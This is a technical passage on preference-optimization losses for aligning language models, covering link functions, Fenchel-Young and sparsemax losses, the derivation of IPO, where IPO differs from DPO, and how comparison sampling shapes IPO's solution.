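For the squared loss with target $m$, $\Phi(u) = (u-m)^2$, the derivative of the average loss is $2u - 2m(2\eta - 1)$, which is zero at the best margin, $m(2\eta - 1)$. For the hinge loss, the average loss is the straight line $1 - (2\eta - 1)u$ between $u = -1$ and $u = 1$. Its lowest point is at $u = 1$ if most labellers prefer $y_1$ and at $u = -1$ if most prefer $y_2$. Going beyond 1 doesn't help, because the loss on the dissenting labels keeps growing.

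| Share preferring $y_1$ | Logistic | Squared, $m = 1$ | Hinge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | Anything from −1 to 1 |
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.20 | 1 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 0.80 | 1 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 0.98 | 1 |
| 100% | No finite value | 1 | Anything from 1 up |

These differences change the policy even when the penalty and the preferences stay the same. Suppose a prompt has only two responses, equally likely under the reference, the penalty is KL with $\beta = 1$, and 90% of labellers prefer the first. The logistic loss leads to a policy that gives the first response probability 0.90. The squared loss leads to 0.69 and the hinge loss to 0.73.

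We can also work backwards from a loss to the choice behaviour it suits. If $\Phi$ is differentiable, setting the derivative of the average loss to zero and solving for $\eta$ gives

$$\eta = \frac{\Phi'(-u)}{\Phi'(u) + \Phi'(-u)}.$$

If people choose according to this link function, the best margin for each pair equals the true reward gap. The logistic loss gives $\sigma(u)$, the Bradley-Terry link. The squared loss gives $\tfrac12(1 + u/m)$, which is a probability only when the gap is no larger than $m$. The exponential loss $e^{-u}$, used in AdaBoost, gives $\sigma(2u)$, so it also suits Bradley-Terry preferences but halves the reward gaps. The hinge loss has no usable link, because its best margin is 1 for both a 60% preference and a 99% one.

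A designer can instead start from the link, the function $F(u)$ that gives the probability of preferring a response whose reward is higher by $u$. If $F(u) + F(-u) = 1$, then $-\log F(u)$ is a loss whose average is lowest at the true gap. *Preference Optimization for Combinatorial Optimization Problems* (2025) lists the Thurstone model beside Bradley-Terry as a way to turn rewards into preferences. In the standard Thurstone model, $F$ is the cumulative normal distribution, so a reward gap of 1 gives an 84% preference and a gap of 2 gives 98%, compared with 73% and 88% under Bradley-Terry. At a margin of −3, the Thurstone loss is 6.6 and the logistic loss is 3.0. A developer who assumed the Thurstone model and kept the KL penalty would apply the Thurstone loss to the same log-ratios that DPO uses.

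*DPO Unchained* argues that a DPO-style algorithm can be designed without starting from one specific model of human choice. Its result still assumes, among other things, that the loss is proper and that choices have a certain abstract structure. The question therefore becomes whether those assumptions are acceptable, rather than which function should replace DPO's sigmoid.

### When the margins have to fit together

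So far, we have assumed that each pair of responses can have any margin. In practice the margins come from one score per response, so the margin of A over C must equal the margin of A over B plus the margin of B over C. If the outer loss doesn't match how people choose, the best-fitting scores are therefore a compromise between the pairs.

If labellers follow Bradley-Terry and responses A, B and C have rewards (2, 1, 0), A beats B 73.1% of the time, B beats C equally often, and A beats C 88.1% of the time. Taken pair by pair, the squared loss with target 1 is minimised at margins of 0.462, 0.462 and 0.762. These margins are inconsistent, because the margin between A and C must equal the sum of the other two, which is 0.924. If labellers compare all three pairs equally often, margins of 0.408, 0.408 and 0.816 minimise the total loss. With a KL penalty, $\beta = 1$ and the reference (0.5, 0.3,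 0.2), these margins give the policy (0.635, 0.253, 0.112). The RLHF optimum for the true rewards, which DPO recovers, is (0.784, 0.173, 0.042).

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) observe in *Generalized Preference Optimization* that the reward learned with a squared loss is, up to a constant, the average probability that a response beats another drawn from the same source as the data. This probability is multiplied by 2 if the target is 1, and by 1 if the target is ½. In the example, A wins 70.4% of comparisons on average and B wins 50%, counting a response compared with itself as a tie, so with a target of 1 their rewards differ by 0.408.

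This result requires no assumption about how people choose, so it covers even cyclic preferences. If A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A, all by the same amount, the three average win rates are equal and so are the learned rewards. Tang and colleagues note that the result gives another way to derive IPO.

### Which losses define a choice probability?

Theorem 8.3 relies on the preference model in Definition 8.2 of Mohri and Zhong, where people prefer a response whose reward is higher by $u$ with probability $\exp(-\Phi(u))$. Since labellers must pick one response or the other, the probabilities of the two outcomes have to sum to one:

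$$e^{-\Phi(u)} + e^{-\Phi(-u)} = 1 \quad \text{for every } u.$$

The definition asks only that $\Phi$ be convex, which isn't enough to guarantee this.

| Outer loss | Sum at $u = 0$ | Sum at $u = 1$ | Sum at $u = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Squared, $m = 1$ | 0.736 | 1.018 | 0.368 |
| Hinge | 0.736 | 1.135 | 1.050 |

With the squared loss, no target $m$ makes the sum equal one at every $u$. At $u = 0$ the sum is $2e^{-m^2}$, which equals one only if $m$ is $\sqrt{\log 2}$, about 0.833. With that target, the sum at $u = m$ is 1.0625. The formula also gives strange results for large gaps. With a target of 1, people would prefer a response whose reward is higher by 3 only 1.8% of the time.

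Dividing the two numbers by their sum produces valid probabilities, but the resulting loss is no longer squared. The normalised probability is $\sigma(\Phi(-u) - \Phi(u))$, and for the squared loss the difference is $(u+m)^2 - (u-m)^2 = 4mu$. This is the Bradley-Terry model with rescaled rewards, whose negative log-likelihood is the logistic loss.

Theorem 8.3 therefore covers neither IPO's squared loss as a likelihood nor the hinge loss. A weaker result, Theorem 1 of Tang and colleagues, does cover both losses under a KL penalty. The theorem concerns two ways of using an outer loss. One trains a reward model by applying the loss to differences in reward, then finds the best policy for that reward model. The other applies the loss directly to the policy's log-ratios. Both give the same policy if each step reaches its global minimum.

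The proof needs no model of preferences because the theorem refers to the reward that minimises the loss, which may differ from people's true reward. In the example above, the policy (0.635, 0.253, 0.112) is optimal for the rewards that minimise the squared loss, (0.816, 0.408, 0).

### Building a loss from an entropy

Blondel, Martins and Niculae (2019), in *Learning with Fenchel-Young Losses*, give a general method for constructing a loss from a regulariser. A model produces a vector of scores $\theta$, one for each possible outcome, and its prediction is the $\mu$ that maximises $\langle \theta, \mu \rangle - \Omega(\mu)$, where $\Omega$ is the regulariser. If $\Omega^*(\theta)$ is the value of that maximum and $y$ is the outcome that occurred, the Fenchel-Young loss is

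$$L_\Omega(\theta; y) = \Omega^*(\theta) + \Omega(y) - \langle \theta, y \rangle.$$

The loss measures how far the observed outcome falls short of the best prediction on the model's objective. It is never negative and is convex in the scores. If $\Omega$ is strictly convex, the loss is zero only when the prediction equals the outcome.

A preference comparison has two outcomes, since the first response either wins or loses. Let $p$ be the predicted probability that it wins, give "wins" a score of $u$ and "loses" a score of 0, and let $\Omega$ be the negative of an entropy $H$. The loss when the first response wins is then

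$$\Phi(u) = \max_{0 \le p \le 1} \big[\, p\,u + H(p) \,\big] - u.$$

The maximisation resembles the RLHF objective because both have a reward term and a term that favours uncertainty. But $p$ describes the result of one comparison, whereas the policy in RLHF is a distribution over all possible responses to the prompt.

With Shannon entropy, the best $p$ is $\sigma(u)$, the maximum is $\log(1 + e^u)$, and subtracting $u$ leaves $\log(1 + e^{-u})$, the logistic loss.

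With Tsallis entropy at $q = 2$, $H(p)$ is $p(1-p)$. The best $p$ is $(1+u)/2$ when $u$ is between −1 and 1, and it stays at 0 or 1 outside that range. Substituting it gives

$$\Phi(u) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } u \ge 1, \\ (1-u)^2/4 & \text{if } -1 < u < 1, \\ -u & \text{if } u \le -1. \end{cases}$$

This is the two-outcome version of the sparsemax loss that Martins and Astudillo introduced. They derived it differently, by looking for a loss whose gradient, like that of the logistic loss, is the predicted distribution minus the observed one. They also note that the two-outcome case was already known in robust statistics as the modified Huber loss.

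Other values of $q$ give a continuous family, which supplies a natural formula for the $\Phi_q$ that Mohri and Zhong's table leaves undefined. Its best margin for a preference probability $\eta$ is

$$u = \frac{\eta^{q-1} - (1-\eta)^{q-1}}{q-1},$$

which approaches $\operatorname{logit}(\eta)$ as $q$ approaches 1 and equals $2\eta - 1$ at $q = 2$. For $q$ above 1, the loss reaches exactly zero at a margin of $1/(q-1)$, a value Blondel and colleagues derive for Tsallis entropies in general.

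| Margin $u$ | Logistic ($q = 1$) | $q = 1.5$ | Binary sparsemax ($q = 2$) | Squared, $m = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 2.127 | 2.000 | 2.000 | 9 |
| −1 | 1.313 | 1.062 | 1.000 | 4 |
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.390 | 0.250 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.313 | 0.062 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.127 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.049 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

Blondel and colleagues prove that, for entropies that are a sum of separate terms, the loss can reach zero at a finite margin exactly when the predicted distribution can assign zero probability to some outcomes. For smooth entropies, both properties depend on whether the slope of each term stays finite at zero. The same condition determines whether a Bregman penalty can guarantee an interior policy.

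The squared loss comes from the same quadratic regulariser, $\tfrac12\|\mu\|^2$, without the requirement that the prediction be a probability distribution. The prediction is then just the score vector, and the loss is $\tfrac12\|y - \theta\|^2$. Giving the two outcomes scores of $u/2$ and $-u/2$ and writing a win as (1, 0) turns this into

$$\tfrac12\Big[\big(1 - \tfrac{u}{2}\big)^2 + \big(\tfrac{u}{2}\big)^2\Big] = \tfrac14 (u-1)^2 + \tfrac14.$$

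Between −1 and 1, the squared loss equals the binary sparsemax loss plus a constant, so the two losses have the same best margin, $2\eta - 1$, whenever labellers sometimes disagree. They differ outside that range. A margin of 3, for example, corresponds to a "probability" of 2 on the straight line. The sparsemax loss caps the probability at 1 and is zero there, whereas the squared loss penalises the excess.

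The binary sparsemax loss also fails the test for Definition 8.2, with a sum of 1.558 at $u = 0$. It has a valid link function, but it isn't the negative log-likelihood of its own predictions. Blondel and colleagues explain that minimising a Fenchel-Young loss is equivalent to maximising likelihood for Shannon entropy, but not in general. The difference is useful here because, when a label contradicts a prediction made with certainty, the sparsemax loss is only the size of the wrong margin, whereas the negative log-likelihood would be infinite.

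### Another reading of Mohri and Zhong's table

The rows of the table make sense if the regulariser in the first column acts on the outcome of a comparison instead of on the policy. Shannon entropy over the two outcomes, win and lose, gives DPO's logistic loss. The squared norm, without the constraint that probabilities lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1, gives a squared loss like IPO's. Tsallis entropy gives a family that contains the binary sparsemax loss at $q = 2$, which fits the table's label "Sparsemax" and its citation of Martins and Astudillo.

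This reading also explains why the last two rows can have different losses even though they describe the same penalty on the policy at $q = 2$. When used to regularise a prediction about two outcomes, the squared norm and Tsallis entropy differ in whether the prediction has to be a probability, which is enough to produce different losses.

This is an interpretation, and it differs from how Mohri and Zhong present the table, where each regulariser penalises the policy. It also doesn't explain the target of $\beta/2$ in the IPO row, because that target depends on how one codes a win as a number.

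DPO makes the two levels easy to confuse because it uses Shannon entropy at both. The KL penalty gives a softmax over all the responses, and Bradley-Terry is a softmax over the two being compared. If a prompt has only two responses, equally likely under the reference, and $\beta = 1$, the optimal policy picks the better one exactly as often as a Bradley-Terry labeller prefers it. The penalty on the policy would determine the outer loss if labellers chose by maximising reward plus an entropy bonus of the same type as the penalty. But nothing in the RLHF objective requires this, and a developer's choice of penalty doesn't change how people judge text.

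### Sparse policies and sparse preference probabilities

Tsallis entropy at $q = 2$ can produce zeros in the policy or in the preference probabilities. A sparse policy never gives certain responses, while a sparse preference probability is a prediction that one response will win every comparison with another. The penalty controls whether the policy is sparse and the outer loss controls whether the preference probabilities are, so a method can have either kind of sparsity without the other.

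For example, suppose the penalty is squared-Euclidean with $\beta = 4$ and the labellers are Bradley-Terry. With rewards (2, 1, 0), the optimal policy never answers C, but labellers still prefer C to A 12% of the time. Now suppose the penalty is KL with $\beta = 1$ and the labellers follow the sparsemax link, $(1+u)/2$ cut off at 0 and 1, where $u$ is the reward gap. Every gap is at least 1, so these labellers always prefer A to B and C, and B to C. The optimal policy still gives all three responses positive probability, at (0.784, 0.173, 0.042).

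When preferences are certain, they lose information about the size of the rewards. In the second case, the sparsemax loss is zero for any policy that ranks A above B and B above C with margins of at least 1 between A and B and between B and C. We therefore can't use the data to tell the RLHF optimum, which meets this condition, from a policy with margins of 5, which also meets it but answers A 99.6% of the time.

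The "Sparse-DPO" of the table would most naturally be the binary sparsemax loss applied to DPO's log-ratios, which gives sparse preference probabilities and a policy with no exact zeros. No published method of that name seems to exist, and work with similar names uses "sparse" in other senses:

- *SparsePO* (2024) learns sparse masks over the tokens of a response, so that some tokens count more than others in the preference loss.
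- *Constrain Alignment with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) combines a token-level version of DPO with sparse autoencoders, networks that describe a model's internal activity using a few active features at a time.
- Sasaki and Sato (2026), in *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization*, study why ordinary DPO makes sparse changes to a model's weights. They trace part of the effect to the logistic loss, which neither gives zero probabilities nor reaches zero itself.

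### Where the named methods fit

Each method has its own position when the penalty and the outer loss are placed on separate axes. SLiC, an earlier method, uses a hinge loss, and *Beyond Reverse KL* introduces f-DPO.

| Penalty on the policy | Logistic | Squared | Hinge | Binary sparsemax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL | DPO | IPO | SLiC | The likely meaning of "Sparse-DPO" |
| Forward KL, Jensen-Shannon, α-divergences with $0 < \alpha < 1$ | f-DPO | No common name | No common name | No common name |
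| Half squared Euclidean | Logistic loss on probability differences | The table's IPO row, read literally | No common name | The table's Tsallis row at $q = 2$, read literally |

The positions of DPO, IPO and SLiC follow Tang and colleagues, who treat all three as losses on the same difference of log-ratios and leave out a supervised training term in the original SLiC. Mohri and Zhong remark that IPO keeps the logarithmic score, which puts IPO in the same cell.

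A developer might pick a column for reasons other than a theory of how people choose. Mohri and Zhong compare outer losses by how well they work when a model can't separate responses as far as the loss requires. They compute the ratio $\Phi(K - \gamma)/\Phi(-\gamma)$, where $\Phi$ is the outer loss, $K$ is the largest possible difference in score and $\gamma$ is the required difference. A smaller ratio gives a better guarantee on the ranking error. For $K = 5$ and $\gamma = 9$, the ratio is 0.45 for the logistic loss, 0.25 for the squared hinge, $\max(0, 1-u)^2$, and 0.125 for the cubic hinge. However, the ratio describes a worst-case bound, and steeper losses are more sensitive to mislabelled pairs. At a margin of −4, the cubic hinge is about 76 times as steep as the logistic loss.

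Tang and colleagues compared six outer losses, all with the KL score. They trained models to summarise text, used an 11-billion-parameter preference model as the judge, and varied $\beta$ for each loss. Every loss produced a similar trade-off between win rate and KL divergence from the starting model, with a similar peak. In a second test, where a prompted PaLM-2 model judged 2,000 summaries, the losses again performed about equally well, and choosing the right $\beta$ mattered more than choosing the loss.

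The best $\beta$ was about 1 for the squared loss and the squared hinge, and about 10 for most of the other losses. Tang and colleagues show that any smooth outer loss resembles a squared loss while the policy is close to the reference, with a relative penalty strength of $|\Phi''(0)/\Phi'(0)|$. This ratio is ½ for the logistic loss and 1 for the squared loss, which would explain at most a twofold difference in the best $\beta$. It is also 1 for the exponential loss, yet at large $\beta$ that loss let the policy drift about as far as the logistic loss did. The losses' behaviour at large margins must therefore matter too. The exponential and logistic losses keep pushing a large margin up, while the squared hinge stops and the squared loss pushes it back down.

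Of the losses tested, the squared hinge is also the most similar to the binary sparsemax loss, since it is exactly four times as large at every margin above −1. Its ordinary performance suggests that "Sparse-DPO", meaning a KL penalty with a sparsemax loss, would work about as well as DPO once $\beta$ is tuned. The evidence comes from one summarisation task and AI judges, so it doesn't show whether any of these losses fits human choices better than the others.

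## Is IPO the squared-Euclidean case?

No, IPO penalises distance from the reference policy with KL, as DPO does. Its loss squares an error in a log-ratio, whereas a squared-Euclidean penalty squares the difference between the trained policy and the reference policy. IPO differs from DPO because it maximises the share of comparisons a response wins instead of its Bradley-Terry reward.

### An objective that rewards winning

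Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, set out to avoid the assumption that every response has a hidden reward. Their objective, called ΨPO, uses preference probabilities directly. Let $p(y \succ y')$ be the probability that a person prefers $y$ to $y'$, and let $\mu$ be the distribution that supplies the responses labellers compare. For one prompt, the objective is

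$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi,\; y' \sim \mu}\big[\Psi\big(p(y \succ y')\big)\big] - \tau\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

Here $\Psi$ is any non-decreasing function, and $\tau$ is the penalty strength, written $\beta$ until now. We use the paper's symbol for IPO because other papers on the method use $\beta$ for different quantities.

If $\Psi$ is the log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, and preferences follow Bradley-Terry, then $\Psi(p(y \succ y'))$ equals $r(y) - r(y')$. Averaging over $y'$ leaves $r(y)$ minus a constant, so the objective becomes ordinary RLHF and has the same solution as DPO. IPO takes $\Psi(p) = p$, the identity function that gives the method its name. The reward of a response is then its average win rate against $\mu$:

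$$p(y \succ \mu) = \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \mu}\big[p(y \succ y')\big].$$

The log-odds give far more weight to near-certain wins than the identity does. Raising a preference from 50% to 60% adds 0.41 to the log-odds, and raising it from 99% to 99.9% adds 2.31. Under the identity, the same changes add 0.1 and 0.009. The log-odds of a 100% preference are infinite, so no finite penalty can outweigh them, whereas the identity gives a 100% preference a value of only 1.

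Because the penalty is KL, the optimal policy has the same form as in the derivation of DPO, with the win rate in place of the reward:

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{p(y \succ \mu)}{\tau}\right).$$

### From the optimum to a squared loss

Let $h_\pi(y, y')$ be the gap between the log-ratio scores of two responses:

$$h_\pi(y, y') = \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} - \log\frac{\pi(y')}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y')}.$$

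The normalising constant cancels between two responses, as it does for DPO, so the optimal policy satisfies, for every pair,

$$h_{\pi^*}(y, y') = \frac{p(y \succ \mu) - p(y' \succ \mu)}{\tau}.$$

Azar and colleagues solve these equations by least squares. They square the difference between the two sides and average over pairs drawn from $\mu$, which gives a loss that is zero at $\pi^*$. The square enters at this step, after the penalty has been used to derive the equations.

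The win rates in the loss are still unknown, since a dataset records only who won each comparison. Azar and colleagues therefore replace the difference in win rates with the label $I(y, y')$, which is 1 if $y$ won and 0 if it lost:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y, y' \sim \mu}\left[\left(h_\pi(y, y') - \frac{I(y, y')}{\tau}\right)^2\right].$$

Using the label as the target instead of the difference between the two win rates changes the loss only by a constant that doesn't depend on the policy. This holds even though the average label for a given pair is $p(y \succ y')$, which generally isn't that difference. Because $h_\pi$ is one term for $y$ minus the same term for $y'$, the loss depends on the labels only through each response's average result against all its opponents, which is its win rate.

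Each recorded comparison supplies two terms, one with the winner first and a label of 1, and one with the loser first and a label of 0. Their average is

$$\frac12\left[\left(h - \frac1\tau\right)^2 + h^2\right] = \left(h - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2 + \frac{1}{4\tau^2}, \qquad h = h_\pi(y_w, y_l).$$

Dropping the constant leaves the IPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(h_\pi(y_w, y_l) - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2\right].$$

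The published algorithm also multiplies the loss by $\tau$, which changes the size of the training steps but not the location of the minimum.

### What the derivation assumes

Replacing win rates with labels requires both responses in a pair to be drawn independently from the same distribution $\mu$. Suppose A always beats B, both always beat C, the reference is uniform and $\tau = 1$. If labellers compare all three pairs equally often, minimising the IPO loss gives the policy (0.448, 0.321, 0.230), which is optimal for a uniform $\mu$. If they compare A with B and B with C equally often but never A with C, it gives (0.506, 0.307, 0.186). People's preferences are the same in both cases, but the second dataset breaks the sampling assumption.

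Azar and colleagues also assume that $\mu$, the reference policy and every candidate policy give positive probability to the same responses. Under this assumption, they prove that the loss has a single minimum. The proof treats the logit of each response as a free parameter, which makes the loss a convex quadratic in the logits. The proof doesn't carry over to the weights of a neural network.

The paper's appendix gives an example without shared support. The reference is uniform over three responses, but labellers see only the first two, so the loss fixes the ratio of the first probability to the second and leaves the third free. If the first response always wins and $\tau = 1$, the ratio is about 1.65, so (0.600, 0.364, 0.036) and (0.330, 0.200, 0.470) both minimise the loss.

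Finally, the loss on actual labels equals the loss on win rates only in expectation. Suppose 80% of people prefer the first of two equally likely responses. With $\tau = 1$, the optimal policy gives that response a probability of 0.574. Training on a single comparison instead gives it a probability of 0.622 if it won and 0.378 if it lost.

### When one response always wins

Azar and colleagues illustrate how IPO differs from DPO with an example in which two responses are equally likely under both the reference policy and $\mu$, and people always prefer the first, $y_1$. DPO's loss, $\log(1 + e^{-\tau h})$, keeps falling as the log-ratio gap $h$ grows, so training drives the probability of $y_1$ towards 1 at any $\tau$.

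In IPO, $y_1$ ties with itself half the time and beats $y_2$ the other half, so its win rate is $\tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac12 + \tfrac12 \cdot 1 = \tfrac34$. The win rate of $y_2$ is $\tfrac14$. The optimal gap is the difference between these win rates divided by $\tau$, which is $1/(2\tau)$. The probability of $y_1$ is therefore $\sigma(1/(2\tau))$, or 0.622 at $\tau = 1$.

The table gives the optimal probability of $y_1$ for this case and for less certain preferences.

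| Share preferring $y_1$ | DPO, $\tau = 0.1$ | DPO, $\tau = 1$ | DPO, $\tau = 10$ | IPO, $\tau = 0.1$ | IPO, $\tau = 1$ | IPO, $\tau = 10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | over 0.999 | 0.800 | 0.535 | 0.953 | 0.574 | 0.507 |
| 99% | over 0.999 | 0.990 | 0.613 | 0.993 | 0.620 | 0.512 |
| 100% | tends to 1 | tends to 1 | tends to 1 | 0.993 | 0.622 | 0.512 |

Both methods have a KL penalty of the same strength, so the difference in the last row comes from the outer loss, not the regulariser. Tang and colleagues compared several outer losses on a similar small problem, all with the KL score, and the hinge and squared hinge losses also kept the policy closer to the reference than the logistic loss did.

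DPO still responds normally to $\tau$ when the observed preference is 99%, so the failure requires unanimous labels. Unanimous labels are common in small samples. If 80% of people prefer $y_1$ and three randomly chosen people label the pair, all three choose $y_1$ about 51% of the time. When each pair has only one label, the observed preference is always 0% or 100%.

Azar and colleagues suggest that this problem affects standard RLHF less because its reward model doesn't fit the labels perfectly. Fitting unanimous labels perfectly would require infinite rewards, but developers regularise the reward model, which keeps its outputs finite. The KL penalty can then still keep the policy near the reference. DPO has no separate reward model, so it lacks this protection.

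They also trained small policies over three responses by gradient descent, running each setting ten times for 18,000 steps. The first dataset contained one comparison for each pair, with A beating B and C, and B beating C. DPO moved towards always choosing A at every $\tau$ they tried, while IPO stayed closer to the uniform reference as $\tau$ increased.

Another experiment was meant to show that DPO drives the probability of a response with no wins, C, to zero. The dataset printed in the paper contains only one win for A over B and one for B over A. Neither loss depends on C's logit on these data, so C must have lost at least one comparison to produce the reported result. If B also beat C once, DPO would push C's probability towards zero, whereas IPO at $\tau = 1$ would leave it at 0.233.

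In a last test with four responses, A beats B 99% of the time, B beats C 75% of the time, C beats A 75% of the time, and D beats each of the others 75% of the time. Azar and colleagues report that at $\tau = 0.1$ IPO favours D and DPO favours A, and they attribute DPO's choice to the 99% preference. But if labellers compare all pairs equally often, minimising the DPO loss ranks responses by average win rate, and D has the highest at 69%, against 50% for A. The reported result must therefore also depend on how Azar and colleagues sampled the pairs or trained the policies.

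These experiments involve no language model, and Azar and colleagues leave that test to later work.

### The remark in *Mind the Gap* and the scale of the target

Mohri and Zhong write that IPO "retains the entropic regularization geometry", and Azar and colleagues' derivation supports this. Mohri and Zhong's table, however, lists IPO beside the squared $L_2$ norm, which is wrong if the table's regulariser means the penalty on the policy.

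The table's loss formula, $(u - \beta/2)^2$, has a separate problem with scale. Papers write IPO's target in several ways, depending on what $\beta$ means and whether it multiplies the log-ratio gap $h$. The last column below gives the parameter value for which the target for $h$ is 5.

| Source | IPO loss | Meaning of the parameter | Value for a target gap of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azar and colleagues | $\big(h - \tfrac{1}{2\tau}\big)^2$ | $\tau$ is the penalty strength | 0.1 |
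| Ramesh and colleagues | $\big(h - \tfrac{1}{2\beta}\big)^2$ | $\beta = \tau$ | 0.1 |
| Tang and colleagues | $(\beta h - 1)^2$ | $\beta = 2\tau$ | 0.2 |
| Chen and colleagues | $\big(h - \tfrac{\beta}{2}\big)^2$ | $\beta = 1/\tau$ | 10 |

Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, adapt DPO and IPO to prioritise the group of labellers whose preferences the model fits worst. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, study how IPO's solution depends on which responses labellers compare.

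If we use the scaled margin $u = \tau h$ instead of the raw gap $h$, the target is ½ for every $\tau$, because $(\tau h - \tfrac12)^2$ is $\tau^2$ times Azar and colleagues' loss. Tang and colleagues set the target to 1, which doubles the reward that the loss recovers, so their penalty must be twice as strong to give the same policy.

A target of $\beta/2$ is correct only when $\beta$ is the inverse of the penalty strength, as in Chen and colleagues' objective, which multiplies the KL divergence by $1/\beta$. Mohri and Zhong multiply the divergence by $\beta$, so in their notation the target for the raw gap should be $1/(2\beta)$. In the earlier example, where one of two responses always wins, a strong penalty of $\beta = 10$ gives a correct target of 0.05 and a probability of 0.512 for the winner. A target of $\beta/2$ would be 5 and give the winner a probability of 0.993, so a stronger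 penalty would push the policy further from the reference.

Applying the formula inside Theorem 8.3 doesn't fix this. The theorem multiplies the score gap by $\beta$ before applying the outer loss, so the loss would be $(\beta h - \beta/2)^2$. Its minimum is at $h = \tfrac12$ for every $\beta$, so the penalty strength would no longer affect the target.

Ramesh and colleagues give a closed-form solution that shows the correct scaling when training changes only the policy's final layer and the reference is uniform. Each comparison is one row of a linear regression, with the difference between the two responses' features as the input and $1/(2\beta)$ as the target. The fitted weights are proportional to $1/(2\beta)$, so doubling $\beta$ halves every log-ratio gap.

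### What a squared-Euclidean IPO would minimise

We can build the method that the table's row describes by keeping IPO's reward and changing the penalty. The objective becomes

$$\max_\pi\; \sum_y \pi(y)\, p(y \succ \mu) - \frac{\tau}{2} \sum_y \big(\pi(y) - \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\big)^2.$$

For an interior solution, the win rate equals $\tau(\pi^* - \pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a shared constant. Azar and colleagues' replacement of win rates by labels still works, because it needs only a score gap that is one term for each response, and $\pi - \pi_{\text{ref}}$ gives such a gap. The loss is therefore

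$$\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\big(\pi(y_w) - \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)\big) - \big(\pi(y_l) - \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)\big) - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2\right].$$

The squared loss for the squared-Euclidean penalty has the same target as IPO's squared loss, but it uses differences between probabilities instead of log-ratios. Combining the same penalty with Bradley-Terry preferences instead gives a logistic loss on probability differences.

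With two equally likely responses, one of which is always preferred, this loss gives the preferred response a probability of $\tfrac12 + 1/(4\tau)$ when $\tau \ge \tfrac12$. At $\tau = 1$ that is 0.75, compared with 0.622 for IPO. At $\tau = \tfrac12$ it reaches 1, compared with 0.731 for IPO. The squared-Euclidean version would therefore produce a deterministic policy at ordinary penalty strengths, which Azar and colleagues designed IPO to prevent.

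For whole texts, this loss would be as hard to train on as the logistic loss on probability differences, because the probabilities are far too small to come near the target (0.5 at $\tau = 1$).

### How sampling changes IPO's solution

IPO's reward is a response's win rate against responses drawn from $\mu$, so the optimal policy depends on which responses labellers compare, even when preferences follow Bradley-Terry. DPO's optimal policy doesn't depend on this under Bradley-Terry, as long as the comparisons link all the responses. For example, suppose A, B and C have Bradley-Terry rewards of 2, 1 and 0. If $\mu$ is uniform, A's win rate is 0.204 above B's, and B's is 0.204 above C's. If $\mu$ is (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), the first gap grows to 0.223 and the second shrinks to 0.166.

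Sampling can also change which response IPO ranks first. Chen and colleagues prove that, for any fixed $\mu$ that covers every response, there are preferences where one response beats each of the others in a majority of comparisons but IPO does not rank it first. In their example for a uniform $\mu$, A beats each of B and C 58.3% of the time, and B beats C 91.7% of the time. The table shows IPO's solution with a uniform reference and $\tau = 0.1$.

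| Sampling distribution $\mu$ | Win rates of A, B, C | IPO policy |
|---|---|---|
| (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 0.556, 0.611, 0.333 | (0.351, 0.611, 0.038) |
| (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) | 0.517, 0.475, 0.392 | (0.514, 0.339, 0.147) |

Under uniform sampling, B comes first because it beats C so often. When most of the sampled opponents are A, B's wins over C have little weight, and A comes first. Chen and colleagues prove that for any majority winner like A, some sampling distribution puts it first. Finding that distribution in practice requires knowing something about the preferences in advance, and they leave that problem open.

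IPO ranks responses correctly for every $\mu$ if the responses have an order from best to worst and, among any three, people prefer the best to the worst at least as strongly as they prefer the best to the middle one or the middle one to the worst. Bradley-Terry and Thurstone preferences both meet this condition, so for them sampling changes only the size of the gaps between responses. If a few good responses compete with one another and many poor ones lose to all of them, drawing more samples from the good responses widens the gaps among them and makes the policy less varied.

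These effects build up when developers repeat the process, using each new policy to generate the next round of comparisons or as the next reference. In the example where $y_1$ always beats $y_2$, the win rates differ by ½ however the responses are sampled. With a fixed reference and $\tau = 1$, the probability of $y_1$ therefore stays at 0.622 every round. If each round's policy becomes the next reference, every round adds another ½ to the log-ratio gap, and the probability reaches 0.924 after five rounds and 0.993 after ten. The KL penalty in each round then applies only to distance from the latest reference, so no term penalises distance from the original model.

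Cyclic preferences can make the policy oscillate instead. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 90% of the time, and the reference policy stays uniform. If all comparisons come from the current policy, Chen and colleagues' condition implies that the uniform policy becomes unstable once $\tau$ falls below about 0.23. A stronger penalty or a larger share of comparisons from a fixed source can restore stability.

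They tested these predictions on preferences built from HelpSteer, a dataset of human ratings of model responses. For each pair of responses to a prompt, they chose a rating criterion at random and turned the difference in scores into a preference probability. This produced 118 cyclic sets of four responses and 4,924 sets with a consistent order. Over 3,000 simulated rounds, a weaker penalty, more sampling from the current policy or a reference policy closer to the current one generally led to larger oscillations in the cyclic sets and less varied policies in the ordered ones. The simulations used IPO's exact solution at every step, so they leave out the errors from training a language model on limited labels.

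## Which alternatives to KL have been tried, and what did they change?

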